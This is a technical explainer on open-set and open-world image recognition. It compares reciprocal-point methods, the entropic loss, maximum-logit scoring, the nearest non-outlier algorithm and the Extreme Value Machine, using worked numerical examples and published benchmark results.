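Suppose there are two features, with the reciprocal point for dogs at (−1, 0) and the one for frogs at (1, 0). A dog image at (5, 0) has a squared distance of 36 from the dog point and 16 from the frog point, so the classifier chooses "dog", the class whose point is farther away. An unknown image at (0, 0) has a squared distance of 1 from each, so a threshold of 20 rejects it.

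*Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea into a method called ARPL, which also takes the direction of the features into account. It also penalises training images that lie more than a learned distance R from the reciprocal point of their own class. The classification loss pushes images away from that point, while the penalty stops them from moving too far. Known classes should therefore settle around the edge of a limited region, leaving the middle for unknown classes.

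ARPL does not guarantee this for unknown classes, because the theorem behind the penalty covers only training images from the other known classes. In the example, an unknown image at (20, 0) has a squared distance of 441 from the dog point, so the classifier would accept it with more confidence than it would a real dog. The method depends on unknown images landing near the middle. Chen and colleagues observed that most do, because networks tend to produce small-magnitude features for unfamiliar images.

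Developers can also generate images to stand in for the unknown classes. ARPL has an optional stage that does this with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real and that are equally far from all the reciprocal points. These images, called confusing samples, should look like plausible photographs that belong to no known class, and the classifier is trained to give every known class equal probability for them. Because the generator learns only from known classes, its images may not resemble the unknown ones.

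The third option is to train on real background images, the known negatives described earlier. Because a separate output class for such images is not reliable enough, Dhamija and colleagues proposed the entropic open-set loss, which instead trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes whenever it receives a background image. For C known classes, the loss for such an image is

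L(x) = −(1/C) Σ_c log S_c(x)

where S_c(x) is the softmax probability of class c. With three classes, the loss has its minimum of 1.10 when each probability is one third. If a background image of a cat received the raccoon's probabilities of 0.926, 0.046 and 0.028, its loss would be 2.24, so training would reduce the dog probability.

Dhamija and colleagues added a second loss, called objectosphere, which reduces the feature magnitude of background images and raises that of known images above a set minimum. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes the matching score as the softmax probability multiplied by the feature magnitude. The classifier therefore accepts an input only if one class has a high probability and the feature magnitude is large.

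### What softmax discards

Two simple scores, the maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit, require no change to the network. Because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, it cannot tell these two images apart:

| Image | Dog logit | Bird logit | Frog logit | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 9.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.926 | 9.0 |
| Raccoon | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.926 | 4.0 |

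A threshold of 6 on the maximum logit accepts the dog and rejects the raccoon. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, but that level helps detect unknown images whenever they produce weaker responses than known ones.

Softmax also compresses differences in feature magnitude. In a network without bias terms, doubling every feature doubles every logit. Doubling the raccoon's features would raise its logits to 8.0, 2.0 and 1.0. Its maximum logit would double, but its highest softmax probability would rise only from 0.926 to 0.997.

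The maximum logit has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the other classes. A known image with logits of 4, −2 and −2 is almost certainly a dog, with a softmax probability of 0.995. An unknown image with logits of 5, 4.5 and 4 has a softmax probability of only 0.51 but a higher maximum logit. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which score works better.

### The 2021 comparison

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, asked whether an ordinary classifier could match the special methods if it received equally good training. Their main tests used the six small benchmarks that were standard in the field:

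- **MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR10** contain handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and small photographs of objects. Each has ten classes, of which six are known and four unknown.
- **CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50** have four known classes from CIFAR10 and 10 or 50 unknown classes from a related dataset.
- **TinyImageNet** has 20 known and 180 unknown classes.

For each benchmark, the researchers averaged the results over five different divisions into known and unknown classes. They first compared closed-set accuracy, meaning the share of known images labelled correctly when no rejection is allowed, with AUROC. Across an ordinary softmax classifier, ARPL, and ARPL with generated images, the correlation was 0.95. (They left CIFAR+10 out of this plot because its points nearly coincided with those for CIFAR+50.)

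The correlation combines results from several datasets, so it partly reflects how hard each one is. Digits are easy to classify and to separate from unknown digits, while TinyImageNet is difficult in both respects. A better test is to vary the training on a single dataset. On TinyImageNet, Vaze and colleagues trained for longer, varied the training images more and used softer target labels. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 84.2%, and the AUROC of the maximum logit rose from 69.6% to 83.0%. Across the training recipes, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.93.

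They then applied the improved training to the simple scores and to ARPL. The table gives AUROC in percent. OpenHybrid, one of the strongest earlier methods, estimates how probable an input's features are under the training data.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, as earlier papers reported it | 97.8 | 88.6 | 67.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 57.7 |
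| OpenHybrid | 99.5 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 79.3 |
| ARPL with generated images | 99.7 | 96.7 | 91.0 | 97.1 | 95.1 | 78.2 |
| The same, improved training | 99.2 | 96.8 | 93.9 | 98.1 | 96.7 | 82.5 |
| Softmax, improved training | 98.6 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 95.6 | 94.0 | 82.7 |
| Maximum logit, improved training | 99.3 | 97.1 | 93.6 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 83.0 |

The maximum logit beat all previously published results on four of the six benchmarks. When ARPL was also trained with the improved procedure, it and the maximum logit differed by only 0.03 percentage points on average. Most of the gain over the old baseline came from the training. Softmax with improved training already averaged 92.8%, and switching to the maximum logit raised this to 94.6%.

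The old baseline was weak because its networks had been trained too briefly. According to Vaze and colleagues, most papers copied their baseline figures from networks trained for just 30 passes through the data. Vaze and colleagues trained their own simplest version for 100 passes and their final version for 600. Papers that compared a carefully tuned new method with the copied figures therefore credited the method with gains that longer training could have produced.

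Generating images also made ARPL slower to train. One TinyImageNet run took 7.5 hours, compared with 2.5 hours for ordinary training, and Vaze and colleagues found it infeasible to use the generator on larger datasets.

Accuracy and AUROC were less closely related on ImageNet, the larger collection of photographs from which TinyImageNet was drawn. Vaze and colleagues tested networks of several designs that knew 1,000 categories on 1,000 "hard" unknown categories, which were close in meaning to the known ones, and 1,000 "easy" ones, which were more distant. These tests are part of their Semantic Shift Benchmark. The correlation was 0.88 for hard unknowns and 0.63 for easy ones. Squaring these correlations shows that accuracy accounted for about 77% of the variation in AUROC in the hard test and 40% in the easy one. Among networks of a single design, ResNet, the correlation was at least 0.99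 in both tests.

### Does calibration explain the result?

Vaze and colleagues offered a theoretical reason for the correlation, based on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, of 100 known images that it labels with 93% confidence, about 93 should be labeled correctly. Networks usually train with the cross-entropy loss, which reaches its minimum on unlimited data only when the classifier is calibrated. A network with fewer test errors should be closer to that minimum and therefore better calibrated. Its low-confidence answers would then be more reliable signs of error, and perhaps of an unknown class.

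Calibration does not guarantee low confidence on unknown classes, because it is defined only for images that belong to known classes. Two networks could give identical outputs for every dog, bird and frog, while one labels raccoons "dog" with 93% confidence and the other with 40%. If one network is calibrated, so is the other, but only the second is useful for rejecting raccoons. The argument from calibration works only if images from unknown classes resemble difficult images from known ones.

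Vaze and colleagues also offer a more concrete explanation, based on how features change during training. Larger features reduce the network's loss on images it classifies correctly, so training increases their magnitude. On ambiguous images, large features can lead to a confident mistake, so training keeps them smaller. In a network trained on six CIFAR10 classes, the average feature magnitude grew considerably more for known classes than for unknown ones.

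This explains why the maximum logit often works, but the method still depends on the network responding to unknown images as it does to ambiguous known ones. A raccoon with enough dog-like features could produce a large logit. The accepted region is also unbounded, as with a linear SVM, because each logit is a linear function of the features.

Higher accuracy does not guarantee better detection of unknown classes. When Wang and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 network with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, accuracy rose from 95.5% to 95.8%, but the average AUROC of the maximum logit on six out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets fell from 94.4% to 86.6%. They suggest that sharing confidence between two classes reduces the largest responses, on which the score depends. Average AUROC on the open-set tests barely changed. They also report that OOD detection tended to be worse where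 accuracy was higher on large datasets, but not on small ones.

### Background images on larger datasets

Wang and colleagues found that on small datasets, one special method, Outlier Exposure, clearly beat the simple scores. Like the entropic open-set loss, this OOD method trains the network to assign equal probability to every known class for background images. With the maximum logit as the score, it raised the average AUROC from 94.4% to 98.6% on the OOD datasets and from 90.3% to 93.6% on the open-set tests.

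The advantage mostly disappeared with larger networks and datasets. The following AUROC figures, in percent, are for a ResNet-50 with the maximum logit as the score. Places is a collection of scene photographs, and YFCC15M is a large collection of photographs from the web.

| Training | ImageNet, easy / hard unknowns | Bird species, easy / hard unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.3 / 75.1 | 88.3 / 79.3 |
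| ARPL | 79.9 / 74.6 | 83.5 / 75.5 |
| Outlier Exposure with Places | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.2 / 73.8 |
| Outlier Exposure with YFCC15M | 79.4 / 72.6 | 75.2 / 70.3 |

Using Places images helped a little on ImageNet but lowered the AUROC for easy unknown birds by nine points. Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier success on small datasets to overlap between the features of the background images and those of the unknown test images. Such overlap is harder to achieve when the possible unknowns are more varied. A photograph of a street gives a network little information about how an unfamiliar warbler differs from the warblers in its training data.

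### When a special method still pays

Bisgin and colleagues tested combinations of training and scoring methods at a similar scale, drawing the known, background and unknown classes from ImageNet. In one test, the known classes were dog breeds, the background classes were other four-legged animals, and the unknown classes were dissimilar things such as vehicles and food. In another, all three groups came from the same broad categories, so the unknown classes resembled the known ones.

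Bisgin and colleagues measured the share of known images that a system accepts and labels correctly when its threshold is set to accept a fixed share of unknown images. Unlike AUROC, this measure depends on whether the labels are correct. The table gives the results in percent for two limits on the share of unknown images accepted. "Background" marks systems trained with the entropic open-set loss.

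| Training and score | Distant unknowns, 1% limit | Distant unknowns, 10% limit | Similar unknowns, 1% limit | Similar unknowns, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax | 31.9 | 55.0 | not reachable | 54.0 |
| Ordinary, maximum logit | 50.3 | 65.6 | 21.1 | 51.9 |
| Ordinary, OpenMax | 55.4 | 61.6 | not reachable | 54.6 |
| Background, softmax | 40.8 | 66.7 | 29.4 | 56.8 |
| Background, maximum logit | 49.6 | 67.3 | 25.5 | 55.8 |
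| Background, OpenMax | 58.6 | 67.2 | 29.1 | 57.4 |

For distant unknowns, special methods made a large difference. At the 1% limit, OpenMax with background training correctly labelled 58.6% of the dogs, compared with 31.9% for the ordinary softmax score. Even with no rejection, the ordinary network labelled only 67.8% correctly. By AUROC, however, the ordinary network with the maximum logit did better than the OpenMax combination, scoring 96.9% against 95.4%.

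For similar unknowns, the results at the 10% limit all fell between 51.9% and 57.4%, and Bisgin and colleagues concluded that no method offered a reasonable improvement over softmax. The strict 1% limit is a partial exception. With ordinary training, softmax gave so many unknown images a probability indistinguishable from 1 that no threshold could keep wrong acceptances down to 1%. Background training or using the maximum logit made that limit reachable, but the best result was still below 30%.

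The extreme value machine accepts inputs only within a bounded region, but this did not ensure good results. On the network with background training, it correctly labelled only 3.1% of the dogs at the 1% limit for distant unknowns, far fewer than the softmax score did.

Background training helped most when the classes to be rejected were the background classes used in training. In the test with similar classes, Bisgin and colleagues also measured rejection of new photographs from those background classes. At the 10% limit, with the softmax score, the entropic loss raised the share of correctly labelled known images by 22 percentage points, from 43.3% to 65.6%. The gain was less than 3 points when the images to be rejected came from classes absent from training. The entropic loss also outperformed a separate output class for background images in nearly every comparison.

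However, background training slightly reduced closed-set accuracy in the test with similar classes, from 77.7% to 76.3%. OpenMax also has several settings to tune, and Bisgin and colleagues found no values that worked best across datasets and training methods. They tested only one network design.

A sensible starting point is therefore an accurate network that rejects inputs whose maximum logit falls below a threshold, with the softmax score tested for comparison. Background training is worth adding when the developer can collect images like those the system will need to reject, such as cats and foxes for a dog classifier. OpenMax is worth the extra tuning mainly when wrong acceptances must be rare and unknown inputs are likely to look very different from the known classes.

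## How does the nearest non-outlier algorithm reject unknowns and add classes?

The nearest non-outlier algorithm (NNO) stores one average feature vector for each known class. It rejects an input that is too far from every average, and it learns a new class by storing that class's average. Bendale and Boult designed it to satisfy their definition of open-world recognition, which lists the parts a system needs to reject unknown classes and later learn them.

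### The four parts of an open-world system

The definition requires the following parts:

1. A recognition function F takes an input and returns the number of a known class, or 0 for "unknown". It uses a separate score for each known class, and each score must keep open-space risk under control.
2. A novelty detector ν takes all the scores for an input and decides whether the input is novel. If it is, F returns 0. Otherwise F returns the class with the highest score.
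3. A labelling process L gives the correct class for each rejected input.
4. An incremental learner I uses the labelled inputs to add one score function for every new class. The new functions must control open-space risk too.

Suppose a system can recognize dogs, cats and frogs, and it rejects 40 photographs of raccoons, 25 of owls and 10 blurred ones of dogs. The labelling process finds two new classes, so the learner adds two score functions, and the system can now recognize five classes. The blurred photographs take the labellers some time but add no class. If F labels a photograph of another raccoon "dog", the photograph never reaches the labelling process, so the system cannot learn from it.

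Bendale and Boult write that all these steps should ideally be automatic, but they assume that people do the labelling. NNO uses the simplest novelty detector they propose, a threshold on the highest score.

### Learning which differences matter

NNO extends the nearest class mean (NCM) classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the closest mean. With ordinary distances NCM performs poorly, because features that have nothing to do with the class count as much as useful ones. Mensink, Verbeek and colleagues (2013), in *Distance-Based Image Classification*, improved it by learning a linear map W that rescales and combines the features before NCM measures any distances:

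d_W(x, μ_c) = ‖Wx − Wμ_c‖²

Here x is the input and μ_c is the mean of class c. A distance learned from data in this way is called a learned metric. The map usually also reduces the number of features, which saves computation.

For example, suppose one feature measures fur and another measures brightness. The mean is (0, 0) for dogs and (4, 1) for frogs, and a brightly lit dog is at (1, 5). Its squared distance is 26 from the dog mean and 25 from the frog mean, so NCM labels it "frog". If W halves the brightness feature, the squared distances become 7.25 and 13, and NCM labels it "dog".

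Mensink and colleagues learned W by converting the squared distances to probabilities with a softmax and maximising the average log-probability of the correct class. In the example, halving the brightness feature raises the probability of "dog" from 0.38 to 0.95. Each training step shrinks the distance between an image and the mean of its own class and stretches the distances to the other means, most of all for the wrong classes with the highest probabilities. A softmax over distances works for learning W because every training image belongs to a known class, but it is a poor basis for rejection.

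All classes share W, so NCM only has to learn a new class's mean, whereas many other linear classifiers need to train a new set of weights. Mensink and colleagues computed means for about 10,000 ImageNet classes in 48 minutes of processor time, using a metric learned on 1,000 classes. Training support vector machines (SVMs) on the same features took 280 days. However, the SVMs were more accurate. Their top answer was wrong for 78.1% of images, compared with 86.1% for NCM.

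This shortcut works only if the metric also suits classes it was not trained on. Mensink and colleagues learned W on 800 classes, added the means of 200 others, and classified new images from those 200 among all 1,000 classes. The correct class was missing from the top five answers for 40.0% of the images. This error rate was 36.5% with a metric learned on all 1,000 classes and 66.6% with ordinary distances. With a richer set of image features, leaving the 200 classes out of metric training raised the error by more, from 30.6% to 37.8%. About 100 images per new class were enough for a stable mean.

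### Adding a limit to the distance

NCM always chooses the closest mean, even if it is very far away. NNO adds a radius τ, which serves as its acceptance threshold. The score for class c is

f_c(x) = A × (1 − ‖Wx − Wμ_c‖/τ)

where A is a positive constant. The score is highest at the class mean, falls in a straight line to zero at distance τ, and is negative beyond that. Mancini, Karaoguz and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge is Never Enough*, restate the algorithm with the negative scores set to zero, which leads to the same decisions.

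The whole algorithm has four steps:

1. Learn W on the initial classes and store the mean of each class.
2. Choose τ by treating some of the initial classes as unknown.
3. For each new input, compute the score for every class. Answer "unknown" if all the scores are zero or below, and otherwise return the class with the highest score.
4. When people have labelled images of a new class, store their mean alongside the others. W and τ stay the same.

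For step 2, Bendale and Boult divided the initial classes into a "known" and an "unknown" group in three ways. They chose the τ with the best F-measure among those that gave a recall of at least 90%. Accuracy alone would be a bad guide, because a system tested mainly on unknown classes can get a high accuracy by rejecting everything. The procedure gave a τ of about 5,000, which is meaningful only in the units of their features.

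When Bendale and Boult changed τ by 20%, accuracy on tests with unknown classes changed only slightly. Much smaller values of τ made NNO reject many images that it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

The order of the steps has a weakness, however. The pseudocode learns W on all the initial classes and only then treats some of them as unknown, so training has already moved images of these stand-in classes away from the means of the others. W was not trained to separate images of truly unknown classes, which may therefore lie closer to the known means. A radius that rejects the stand-ins may accept these images.

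### A worked example

Suppose W reduces each photograph to two features, τ is 2, and the projected means are (0, 0) for dogs and (5, 0) for frogs. The table leaves out the constant A. For comparison, the last column gives the highest probability from a softmax over the same distances.

| Input | Distance to dog mean | Distance to frog mean | Highest score | NNO's answer | Highest softmax probability |
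|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.50 | dog | 0.82 |
| (2.5, 3) | 3.9 | 3.9 | −0.95 | unknown | 0.50 |
| (−100, 0) | 100 | 105 | −49 | unknown | 0.92 |

As in the earlier single-feature example, the softmax assigns its highest confidence to the distant input, here at (−100, 0). NNO rejects both that input and the one at (2.5, 3).

Suppose the input at (2.5, 3) is a photograph of a raccoon, and NNO also rejects two more raccoon photographs at (3.1, 3.4) and (1.9, 2.6). A person labels all three, and NNO stores their mean, which is (2.5, 3). If NNO receives the first photograph again, its distance from the raccoon mean is 0 and its score is 1, so NNO classifies it as a raccoon.

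The dog and frog means have not moved, but some labels near the new mean change. An input at (1.3, 1.5) is 1.98 from the dog mean, so NNO used to label it "dog". It is only 1.92 from the raccoon mean, so NNO now labels it "raccoon". Adding a mean can change an old label or "unknown" only to the new class, so it never changes "dog" to "frog" or makes NNO reject an input it used to accept.

The region that NNO accepts can therefore only grow. Suppose foxes are still unknown and some of them lie within 2 units of the raccoon mean. Before it learned raccoons, NNO rejected any of these foxes that weren't also close to the dogs or frogs, but now it accepts them all.

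### What the constant does

Bendale and Boult define the constant as

A = Γ(m/2 + 1) / (π^(m/2) τ^m)

where m is the number of features after the projection and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This is 1 divided by the volume of an m-dimensional ball of radius τ. Because A is positive and the same for every class, it cannot change the sign of a score or the order of the classes. NNO would make exactly the same decisions without it.

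NNO is therefore equivalent to running NCM and then rejecting the answer if the nearest mean is at least τ away. Whenever NNO accepts an input, it gives the same label as NCM with the same W and means. If NCM mistakes a dog for a frog, NNO either makes the same mistake or answers "unknown". On a test without unknown classes, its accuracy is at most equal to NCM's.

Bendale and Boult included the constant to turn the score into a probability. They say that it makes the score integrate to 1 over the ball, as a probability density must, and De Rosa, Mensink and Caputo (2016), in *Online Open World Recognition*, repeat the claim. The integral is actually 1/(m + 1). Dividing by the volume of the ball turns the integral into an average, so the result is the average of 1 − s/τ over the ball, where s is the distance from the centre. In m dimensions the average distance from the centre is τ × m/(m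 + 1), which leaves

1 − m/(m + 1) = 1/(m + 1)

With two features, the score forms a cone over a disc. A cone has a third of the volume of a cylinder with the same base and height, so the integral is 1/3. With 256 features, it is 1/257.

Multiplying A by m + 1 would produce a proper density, but the density would still not be the probability that an input is a dog. For example, with two features and a τ of 0.5, the original score at the class mean is 1.27, which is too large to be a probability. The score can be used to rank classes and decide whether an input lies within the radius, but it should not be shown to users as a confidence level.

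Bendale and Boult also state that NNO "solves" open-world recognition, because it has all the parts in their definition. The definition sets no minimum accuracy, so meeting it is little evidence of how well NNO works. NNO would still meet it with a radius so small that it rejected nearly every dog. Their argument that NNO controls open-space risk relies on the theorem about projections, so it has the same limits as the theorem.

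### The tests on ImageNet

Bendale and Boult tested NNO on the 2010 ImageNet recognition challenge, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. They set aside 500 classes as the source of unknown images. The features came from SIFT, a hand-designed method that describes the pattern of edges in small patches of an image. They represented each image as a list of how often each of 1,000 typical patterns occurred in it.

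In the first experiment, the system learned the metric on 50 classes and then added 50 at a time until it knew 200. In the second, it started with 200 classes and added 100 at a time up to 500. At each stage, the system was tested with 0, 100, 200 and 500 unknown classes. Learning the metric took 15 hours for 50 classes and 22 hours for 200, but adding a class only required calculating its mean.

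NNO was about as accurate as NCM when there were no unknown classes. Adding unknown classes sharply reduced NCM's accuracy but had a much smaller effect on NNO's. In the largest test, with 500 known and 500 unknown classes, NNO's accuracy was almost 74% higher than NCM's in relative terms. Repeating the experiments with three different divisions of the classes changed the results by about one percentage point.

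The 1-vs-set machine, which accepts inputs between two parallel planes, rejected unknown classes slightly better than NNO when both knew 50 classes, but NNO did better when both knew 200. The 1-vs-set machine cannot add classes, so Bendale and Boult could not compare the two while adding classes.

Bendale and Boult also tried thresholding NCM's softmax probability instead. With 100 unknown classes, this was about as accurate as NCM with no rejection, and much worse than NNO. The result fits the worked example, in which the softmax was most confident about the most distant input.

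To check that the gains did not depend on one kind of feature, the researchers ran further tests on the 2012 edition of the challenge with another version of SIFT, a second description of edges (HOG) and a description of texture (LBP). They concluded that the advantage was not specific to one kind, although they mention significant gains over NCM only for SIFT and HOG.

These experiments tested rejection and learning separately. Bendale and Boult added each class from correctly labelled training images, whether or not NNO would have rejected them. In real use, NNO would have to reject enough raccoon images before anyone could label them and compute the class mean, so a poor detector would also slow learning.

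### How much better than never rejecting?

NCM is a very weak baseline for this comparison because it never labels an image "unknown", so it gets every image from an unknown class wrong. If a test has 50 known and 500 unknown classes with equal numbers of images per class, a classifier that never rejects would be right only 9% of the time even if it labeled every image from the known classes correctly. De Rosa and colleagues list an accuracy of 44% for NCM on 50 classes with the same SIFT features, which would fall to 4% in this test. They describe NCM's results with unknown classes as "almost random".

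Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the absolute accuracies behind the 74% gain. They report 19% accuracy for NCM on 500 known classes, with no unknown images. If half the test images were unknown, that would fall to 9.5%, and a 74% relative gain would bring NNO to about 16.5%. Both estimates are probably too high, because the 19% comes from a metric learned on all 500 classes, while Bendale and Boult learned theirs on only 200.

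The estimate also suggests that NNO accepted most of the unknown images. Half of the test images are known and half unknown, so an overall accuracy of 16.5% means that the share of known images labelled correctly and the share of unknown images rejected add up to 33%. NNO could therefore have rejected at most a third of the unknown images. A program that always answered "unknown" would have had an overall accuracy of 50%, although it could not name any known class.

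A later experiment gave a similar result. De Rosa and colleagues built a version of NNO that updates its metric and threshold as images arrive, and tested it on a stream of images from 100 known and 100 unknown classes. The average confidence was almost identical for the two groups, and they concluded that a good threshold was almost impossible to find. This was true with SIFT features and, on a collection of scene photographs, with features from a deep network.

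NNO's large relative gain is therefore good evidence that a distance limit works better than no rejection and than a threshold on NCM's softmax. It is much weaker evidence that the limit reliably separates known classes from unknown ones.

### Do closed-set and open-world results converge?

As Bendale and Boult added classes, NNO's accuracy in tests without unknown classes fell towards its accuracy in tests with them. They conjectured that the two accuracies converge as the number of known classes grows, and that open-world recognition is therefore the more natural setting for large systems. In the earlier version of the paper, they also suggested that open-space risk limits how many classes a system can add.

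The narrowing gap is real, but the design of the test would produce one even if the conjecture were false. Let a be the share of known images that the system labels correctly, b the share of unknown images that it rejects, and u the share of test images that are unknown. Accuracy is a without unknown classes and (1 − u)a + ub with them, so the difference is

gap = u × (a − b)

Bendale and Boult kept the number of unknown classes fixed while the number of known classes grew. This makes u smaller at every stage, so the gap shrinks unless the difference between a and b grows fast enough to compensate.

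NCM shows how strong this effect is because it never rejects anything, so b is always 0. The table starts with the accuracies that De Rosa and colleagues list for NCM and shows the calculated effect of adding 100 unknown classes to each test, assuming every class has the same number of images.

| Known classes | Share of images that are unknown | Accuracy without unknown classes | Accuracy with unknown classes | Gap in percentage points |
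|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 44% | 14.7% | 29.3 |
| 100 | 50% | 36% | 18.0% | 18.0 |
| 200 | 33% | 27% | 18.0% | 9.0 |
| 500 | 17% | 19% | 15.8% | 3.2 |

The gap shrinks by almost 90%, although NCM still cannot detect an unknown class.

For NNO, the gap can also close because a falls. With more known classes, the system has more chances to confuse one with another, so it labels a smaller share of known images correctly. If a drops to the level of b, the gap disappears. If a drops further, the two results cross, and the system becomes more accurate on the test with unknown classes than on the test without them.

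NCM's falling accuracy is also not evidence for the suggestion that open-space risk limits the number of classes. Its accuracy falls from 44% to 19% in tests that contain no unknown images and allow no rejection, and competition among the known classes is enough to explain such a decline.

A more modest version of the conjecture is plausible. A system that recognizes hundreds of dog breeds has to make fine distinctions between them, which would also help it reject an unfamiliar breed. Vaze and colleagues later found a correlation between closed-set accuracy and the detection of unknown classes, which is consistent with this, but they compared different networks and training methods rather than one system as it learns more classes. A direct test would keep the share of unknown images constant while the number of known classes grows, and would measure a and b separately.

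## What replaced the fixed metric and the single threshold?

Later systems still reject inputs that lie too far from the known classes, but they change the parts that NNO fixes in advance or simplifies:

- The linear map W never changes after training on the first classes, so it may have discarded features that later classes need.
- All classes share the radius τ. If dogs lie up to 3 units from their mean and frogs only 0.5, a radius of 2 rejects some dogs and also accepts inputs far from any frog.
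- Each class has a single mean, even if its examples form several separate groups.
- NNO ignores how the examples are spread around the mean. An input 1.5 units away gets the same score whether hundreds of training examples lie near it or none do.

### Updating after every image

De Rosa and colleagues built an online version of NNO, which revises all its settings as images arrive. For each image it makes a prediction, receives the true label, and then makes four updates:

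1. It recalculates the mean of the true class to include the new image.
2. It adjusts W by one small step that makes the true class more probable under the NCM softmax.
3. It updates a bandwidth θ, which records how large distances to the class means typically are.
4. It updates the acceptance threshold.

The bandwidth enters the confidence score for class c:

C_c(x) = e^(−d_W(x, μ_c) / 2θ)

Here d_W is the squared distance after applying W. The score is 1 at the class mean and approaches 0 far away. The system answers "unknown" if the highest score is no greater than the threshold, which is the average confidence that recent images received for their true class. (The paper calls this threshold τ, but it limits confidence, whereas NNO's τ limits distance.)

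If three known images score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 for their true classes, the threshold is their average, 0.7. When the scores of known images are spread evenly around the average, this rule can reject up to about half of those images.

When the first image of a new class arrives, the threshold returns to zero. Every score is above zero, so the system then rejects nothing. If the next image belongs to a known class and scores 0.5, that one image raises the threshold to 0.5. A stream that often introduces new classes would therefore keep the threshold unstable just when unknown inputs are common.

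The bandwidth has a problem too. De Rosa and colleagues describe it as the expected distance to all the class means, but their formula adds the distances instead of averaging them. With 100 classes, an image at a typical distance from its own mean would get a confidence of e^(−1/200), or 0.995. That leaves almost no room for unknown images to score differently from known ones. If the software followed the printed formula, this could help explain why online NNO gave known and unknown images nearly the same average confidence.

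Updating W helps name known classes. De Rosa and colleagues tested this on the 2010 ImageNet challenge without unknown classes, starting with 20 classes and adding 10 at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | 50 classes | 500 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCM, metric fixed after the first classes | 32 | 9 | 6 |
| NCM, metric learned on all classes at once | 44 | 19 | 14 |
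| NCM, metric updated online | 42 | 24 | 19 |
| Nearest ball classifier, metric updated online | 42 | 21 | 16 |

With 1,000 classes, updating the metric gave three times the accuracy of keeping it fixed. However, the online methods need a label for every image, while NNO needs labels only for the images it rejects, so it requires much less labeling.

### Local balls in place of a single mean

The nearest ball classifier in the last row represents a class by many small regions. Each ball has a centre, a radius and a count of the training images of each class that have fallen inside it. When a labelled image arrives, the classifier finds the nearest ball and does one of three things:

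- If the image lies outside the ball, it becomes the centre of a new one, with a radius equal to its distance from the old centre.
- If the image lies inside and the ball's most common class is correct, the centre moves slightly towards the image.
- If the image lies inside and that class is wrong, the ball shrinks.

Indoor and outdoor photos of dogs can therefore occupy separate balls, with empty space between them. The confidence for a class is its share of the nearest ball's images, multiplied by a factor that falls with distance from the ball's centre. If a ball of radius 2 holds nine dogs and one frog, an image at distance 1 from the centre has a confidence of 0.9 × e^(−1/4), or 0.70, for "dog".

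The rule for shrinking the radius has little effect when there are many features. After m mistakes, the radius is its original value times m^(−1/(2 + d)), where d is the number of features after the projection. With two features, 16 mistakes halve the radius, but with 100 features, 1,000 mistakes reduce it by only 7%.

The running threshold settles slowly, so De Rosa and colleagues add a safety margin to it for rejection. The margin is √(ln(nC) / 2n), where C is the number of known classes and n is the number of training images since the last new class. With 100 known classes, it is 1.52 after one image, 0.59 after ten and 0.08 after a thousand. Confidence never exceeds 1, so after learning a class the ball classifier at first rejects everything, whereas online NNO briefly accepts everything.

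In tests with many unknown classes, the ball classifier did better than online NNO. On the two streams of 240,000 images each, from ImageNet and the Places-2 scene photographs, it also gave known images clearly higher confidence than unknown ones. It was less accurate than online NCM in the test without unknown classes, so the local regions seem to help mainly with rejecting unknown images.

### The Extreme Value Machine

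In *The Extreme Value Machine*, Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015) criticised NNO for ignoring the distribution of the data. Their classifier gives every training example a separate boundary, based on how far that example is from examples of other classes.

Take one training image of a dog. If the nearest frog is 4 units away, a boundary halfway between them would be 2 units from the dog. Frogs at 5 and 6 units would put it at 2.5 and 3. The classifier collects these half-distances for a chosen number of the nearest examples from other classes and fits a Weibull distribution to them. The probability that a new input x belongs with the dog x_i is then

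Ψ(x_i, x) = e^(−(‖x_i − x‖/λ)^κ)

The scale λ sets how far the dog's region extends, and the shape κ sets how sharply the probability falls at its edge. With a scale of 2 and a shape of 3, the results are:

| Distance from the dog | Probability of inclusion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.0003 |

The score for a class is the highest probability from any of its examples, or the average of the highest few. The classifier labels an input "unknown" if no class reaches the acceptance threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, it accepts inputs up to 2.6 units from this dog example. Other dog examples have their own scales and shapes, so the region for the whole class can take any form.

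Storing a boundary for every example would take a lot of memory, so the classifier discards redundant ones. A dog is redundant if another dog's boundary covers it with a probability of at least 0.5, which in this example means it is within 1.8 units of that other dog. The classifier keeps the dog that covers the most others, then the one that covers the most of the rest, until every dog is covered. Rudd and colleagues call the examples it keeps "extreme vectors".

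To add a class, the classifier fits boundaries using the new images and the extreme vectors it has kept, then repeats the reduction. This can also change old boundaries. If the new class is "raccoon" and some raccoons lie 2 units from the dog, their half-distance is 1, which tightens the dog's boundary. NNO, by contrast, never shrinks the region it accepts when it learns a class.

Rudd and colleagues compared the Extreme Value Machine with NNO on ImageNet, using features from AlexNet. Both systems started with 50 classes and grew to 200, and each test included up to 200 unknown classes. The Extreme Value Machine had higher accuracy and a higher F-measure at every stage, by a wide margin. Each classifier used the distance measure that suited it, because NNO rejected nearly everything when it compared feature vectors by the angle between them, and the Extreme Value Machine did poorly with Euclidean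 distance.

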